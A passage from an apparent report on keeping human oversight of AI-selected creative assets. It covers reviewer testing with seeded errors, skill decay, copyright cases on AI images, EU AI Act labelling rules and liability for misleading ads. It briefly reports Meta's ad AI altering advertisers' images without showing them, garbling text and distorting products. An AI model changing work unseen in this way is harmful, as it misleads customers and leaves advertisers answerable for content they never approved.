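| Random sample of 60 assets that software approved | Two minor faults, or one followed by another in a second sample of 60 | Return that type of asset from proceed to pick |
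| 60 blind comparisons between an approved pick and a random reject, leaving out ties | Reviewers prefer the approved pick in fewer than 36 | Return that type of asset from pick to recommend |
| 20 seeded errors for one reviewer | 12 to 14 caught | Test with another 20 |
| 20 seeded errors for one reviewer | Fewer than 12 caught | Pause that person's approvals, recheck recent ones, and arrange rest or retraining |

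The sampling rule would return a type of asset with a true fault rate of 5% about 95% of the time. It would also return one with a true fault rate of 1% about 27% of the time, causing some unnecessary reviewing. In the blind comparison, approved picks that are no better than random rejects would pass about 8% of the time. A reviewer who catches 80% of seeded errors on average would catch fewer than 12 about 1% of the time, while one who averages half would do so about 75% of the time.

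Returning work to people helps only if they can catch the faults. If the automatic check is failing and the reviewer catches half the seeded errors, the team may still publish many faults after moving from proceed to pick. Moving from pick to recommend won't help a tired reviewer either, who then has eight images to check instead of one. In those cases the team needs more reviewers, a smaller queue or a later deadline.

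The software should automatically return control to people when a result crosses a threshold. Giving control back to the orchestrator should require a named person's decision and a new test, so that one week without problems isn't enough to remove the safeguard.

### Keeping the skill without watching everything

Reviewers who do well with an automatic check can still do badly without it. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopies (bowel examinations) at several medical centres. After the centres introduced AI to help find growths, the detection rate in procedures done without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or in doctors' effort may explain part of the fall.

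Their mathematical model suggests how good technology could have this effect. With a weak automatic checker, an organisation keeps its people in practice and detects 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. With a much stronger checker, the organisation lets practice lapse. It then detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but only 21.5% when the checker fails. These figures come from a simulation, but they show why a team should test its reviewers without the checker as well as with it.

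Some professions set a minimum amount of practice. American reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep their active status, and those who fall short need 40 hours of supervised work before they resume. Airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. A creative team could have each reviewer spend one session a month checking 20 assets with the automatic checks switched off, then choosing from full, unranked sets of eight candidates. Nobody has shown that this is the right amount, so the team should adjust it based on the unaided catch rate.

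Skill in the craft may matter more for catching faults than familiarity with AI. In the silent-defect experiment, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The experiment included only seven advanced programmers and six beginners, but the result is a reason to let reviewers keep designing and editing so they maintain their skill.

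Rotation can provide some of this practice. Mitchell and colleagues suggest moving people between tasks, or between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, and using missed seeds to trigger a break, a rotation or retraining. Rotation also helps explain changes in the log. If overrides rise when a new reviewer takes over the same kind of work from the same selector, the previous reviewer may have been missing faults, or the new one may have different taste. New reviewers need time to learn the brand, however.

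This monitoring can easily become surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could reuse the data to judge performance, and that people may start trying to improve the measure instead of meeting the goal. A reviewer judged on overrides can improve their record by rejecting a few acceptable images a day, and one judged on review time can do so by leaving each page open for a minute, even as the quality of their reviews falls.

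The team should tell reviewers that it plants errors and why, without saying when. It should show each reviewer their own results, limit who else can see those results, and delete them after a fixed period. Results from a small set of planted errors are too imprecise for ranking staff or setting bonuses. There is little case for tracking eyes or heart rates, since in the programming experiment neither reliably showed who would catch a defect. If several reviewers miss the same fault, the team should first check the length of the queue and what the screen shows reviewers.

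## Recording who chose, for copyright, disclosure and liability

A team's review records can also serve as legal evidence, but how much it matters who made a choice depends on the area of law. Copyright depends on what a person contributed to the work. Under the EU's AI Act, human review can remove the need to label some AI-written text. A company can be liable for a misleading advertisement even if software chose it. The rules below are current as of early December 2026, and a team with a dispute will need a lawyer in the relevant country.

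### Why picking an image doesn't make someone its author

In the United States, a company may have no copyright in an AI-generated image that its reviewer chose and approved. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that prompts alone don't give users enough control over the output to make them its authors.

Some people had urged the U.S. Copyright Office to accept "authorship by adoption", which the law firm Schwabe describes as the view that selecting the output closest to one's vision takes enough judgment to earn copyright. The Office rejected adoption alone as a basis for authorship, according to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*. In a passage quoted in Authors Alliance's *Copyrightability and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Office compares revising a prompt to "re-rolling" dice. Revising gives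 the user more outputs to choose from, but no more control over how the system makes them.

This applies at the recommend stage as well as the pick stage. Comparing all eight candidates may lead to a better campaign, but choosing candidate five doesn't make the reviewer its author.

People can gain some copyright protection by doing more than choosing among outputs. The table combines the Office's conclusions with a passage on editing tools that the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025) reproduces.

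| What the person did | The Copyright Office's position |
|---|---|
| Wrote prompts, even hundreds of them | Not enough by itself |
| Picked one output from several | Not enough by itself |
| Selected parts of an image and regenerated them | May be enough, depending on the case |
| Edited the image creatively | Copyright can cover the edits |
| Selected and arranged AI images creatively | Copyright can cover the arrangement, but not the separate images |
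| Used AI effects in a film made by people | Copyright can cover the film, but not the effects on their own |

The Office applied the rule on arrangement to *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book by Kristina Kashtanova with images from the AI service Midjourney. It registered Kashtanova's text and the selection and arrangement of the images with that text, but not the individual images.

By the same reasoning, someone who chose the example campaign's 20 images and arranged them creatively with their own text might own the copyright in that arrangement. A competitor could still copy a single image. If the orchestrator chose and arranged the images, the claim to the arrangement would probably fail too. An agency should therefore be careful about promising a client the copyright in every asset, because some assets may have no copyright to transfer.

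### What the courts have added

Neither the US Copyright Office nor American courts have drawn a clear line on how much a person must contribute, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). In 2025, a federal appeals court ruled in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a machine can't be an author under the Copyright Act. Mayer Brown reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. But Stephen Thaler had named his machine as the author, so the case didn't test what a human user has to do.

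Jason Allen's lawsuit in Colorado involves a process closer to a creative team's work. Allen entered at least 624 prompts in Midjourney, chose a favourite image and edited it in Photoshop. The U.S. Copyright Office was willing to consider registering the edits if he disclaimed the AI-generated material, but he wanted to register the whole picture. The Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (January 2026) compares him to an art collector who commissions a painting and reviews several attempts before accepting one. Allen argues that the picture reflects his creative decisions and that artists can adopt the results of chance, as photographers do. Law360's case page, *Allen v. Perlmutter*, listed no ruling as of June 2026.

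Even a win for the Office might not settle the matter for current pipelines. The Office states in its brief that the case doesn't concern models released since early 2025, some of which let people edit an image step by step in plain English. By contrast, Allen could only accept a whole image or try again.

AG München's *Urheberrechtlicher Schutz von anhand generativer KI erstellten Erzeugnissen* (2026), a judgment from a local court in Munich, deals with selection more directly. It concerned three AI-generated logos that an acquaintance of their creator had copied onto another website. For one logo, the creator had picked from four suggestions and then asked for changes, such as darker skin on one hand. Another came from a 1,700-character prompt. The court refused to protect any of the logos, holding that merely choosing among an AI's suggestions isn't enough and that a person's creative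 input must dominate the result. It also put the burden of proof on the person claiming copyright. Other German courts don't have to follow this judgment.

A copyright claim over AI-generated work can depend on records made during its creation. China IP Law Update's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection* describes a dispute over an AI-generated picture of a cat pendant. The claimant, Zhou, had no original generation records and tried to recreate the process during the lawsuit. The court found this insufficient, and Zhou also lost on appeal. Judge Wang Yanjie advised creators to keep prompts, sketches, and records of selections and changes as evidence.

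Selection may count for more in China than in the United States or Germany. In another Chinese case, described by Mondaq, the court treated the user's final choice of image as part of the intellectual effort behind it. American creators have less guidance on which records to keep. Authors Alliance notes that copyright registration requires no documentation of the human contribution, so it is unclear what evidence would work best in a later dispute.

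### When human review removes the need for a label

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which sets transparency rules for AI-generated content, has applied since August 2, 2026. Systems already on the market had a grace period, due to end on December 2 according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026). Companies that provide generative systems must add machine-readable marks to the output, according to the European Commission. Organisations that use the systems, which the Act calls deployers, must label deepfakes and some kinds of text. PPC Land (2026) reports that these duties apply to advertisers and agencies as well as media outlets. According to European Commission guidance, designers and freelancers working under an agency's control aren't separate deployers, so the agency must do the labelling.

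The rule on text covers AI-generated or AI-altered text that a deployer publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. The law firm Stephenson Harwood lists politics, public health, consumer safety and cultural developments among such matters. The rule would cover a health charity's article on vaccines, but probably not a slogan for running shoes.

Text needs no label if it has had human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The wording quoted by Pinsent Masons requires both conditions. A second AI model can't supply the human review, and the orchestrator can't hold editorial responsibility because it is neither a person nor a company.

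This exception doesn't apply to images, video or sound. A deepfake is AI-generated or altered material that resembles real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. It needs a label even if people have reviewed it. According to Addleshaw Goddard's explanation of the Commission's guidelines, an AI-generated product image counts as a deepfake if it could mislead people about the real product. An image of a real product against an AI-generated background counts only if it is likely to mislead people about the product. By that test, an image like REI's bicycle with extra handlebars might need a label in the EU.

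Clearly artistic, satirical or fictional works have a lighter disclosure duty, but Stephenson Harwood reports that the Commission interprets those categories strictly. If a work is both informative and creative, the Commission treats it as informative. An advertisement may therefore not qualify for the lighter duty, even if an agency's creative department made it.

An advertiser can't leave labelling to the platform either. Meta is gradually adding an "AI info" notice to ads made or substantially edited with its own generative tools, but not to ads made with other companies' tools. The notice is usually inside a menu, though it appears beside the word "Sponsored" if the image includes a photorealistic AI-generated person. EU rules require that people can see or hear a deepfake label when they first encounter the content, so a notice inside a menu may not be enough. Advertisers can also use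 the notice to detect changes to their ads, because if it appears on an ad they made without AI, Meta's tools have probably changed it.

### Showing that the review was real

In July, the European Commission (2026) published its final guidelines on Article 50, with a separate section on the exception for reviewed text. According to Stephenson Harwood, the review must be substantive, not cursory. IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* reports that signatories to the voluntary code agree to have policies for human review or editorial control before publication, and to ensure that a person or company holds editorial responsibility. The Commission and the EU's AI Board have assessed the code as adequate for demonstrating compliance, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

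Besides a review policy, a team needs evidence of what reviewers actually did. The most useful evidence would be the exact text the reviewer opened, the sources they checked, their changes or objections, and the time of the decision. Timing can rule out a full review, since nobody can read 30 articles of 400 words each in five minutes. An approval without changes isn't suspicious by itself, because some drafts need none. Results from tests with deliberately planted errors can help show that the reviewer usually catches mistakes.

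If software translates or rewrites an article after approval, the safest course is to review the new version or label it.

Article 14 of the Act has stricter requirements for human oversight, but it covers only high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Providers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include making images and videos for an ordinary campaign, but it does include systems intended to target job advertisements or influence how people vote. Agencies that do such work should check whether their systems are covered. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest.

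### Who answers for a misleading advertisement

An advertiser usually can't escape responsibility by proving that software made the choice. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against an advertisement that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a point that matters to their decision, without proving that the advertiser meant to mislead anyone. An agency that helped make the advertisement can also be liable if it knew or should have known that the ad was deceptive. In Britain, the advertising industry's code gives the marketer primary responsibility, though agencies and publishers have obligations too.

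A selection record won't excuse a false claim, but it can help establish who introduced the claim and who knew about it. This could matter to an agency defending itself, or to an advertiser trying to recover its losses from a supplier.

Meta's terms also make advertisers responsible for reviewing its AI's output, and there are good arguments for this rule. The advertiser knows its products and which claims it can prove, while Meta would struggle to check this for millions of advertisers. According to The Next Web, Meta's AI once suggested turning a client's pyjama dress into a shirt and trousers, an error the client could notice much more easily than Meta could. The advertiser also benefits if the altered ad sells more. And if advertisers could blame the software, a misled buyer might have nobody to hold responsible.

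But knowing the product doesn't help an advertiser who never sees the altered image. Meta decides which features are on by default and whether to show the result before it runs, so it can prevent this problem more easily than the advertiser can. Yet the advertiser may still pay for the ad. Abigail Hogue, a marketer, asked for a refund after Meta's AI garbled the text and distorted the products in a campaign she had shot herself. She said the refund still hadn't arrived weeks later.

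A fairer arrangement would have the advertiser answer to customers and regulators for anything that runs in its name, but have the platform pay for errors in versions it never showed the advertiser. A large advertiser may be able to negotiate this, along with previews, notice of new features and a copy of every version that ran. A small one probably can't, so it has to rely on switching features off and keeping its own evidence.

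The same principle applies within a company. It is unfair to blame a reviewer who saw only a thumbnail for a typo that was legible only at full size. A manager needs a record of what was on the reviewer's screen to judge this fairly.

### A minimal record for each asset

The pipeline should save the following for every asset. The entries are invented.

| Field | Example | What it helps to establish |
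|---|---|---|
| Candidates shown | C, E and H at full size, from eight made | Whether the reviewer had real alternatives |
| Selector's choice | C, hidden until the reviewer had chosen | Whether the selector could have influenced the reviewer |
| Person's choice | E, with the art director's name and reason | Who chose, and on what grounds |
| Edits | Art director repainted the sky and wrote the headline; software resized the image | What a person might claim as their own work |
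| Time | Opened at 14:02, chose at 14:04, approved the final file at 14:31 | Whether there was time for a proper review |
| File identifier | Hash of the approved file | Whether the published file is the one the person approved |

Software should create the record as the work happens, since Zhou's later reconstruction failed in court. The team should also keep the prompts and the candidate files, because a record that lists images only by letter is useless if nobody can find the images. If an advertising platform changes the asset after upload, the new version needs its own entry naming the platform as the editor.

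Some assets will go out without anyone choosing them. For those, the "person's choice" field should contain "none" and the rule that allowed publication. If the software instead fills in the name of whoever was on duty, the company will have a false record of human review, and that employee may be blamed for an image they never saw.
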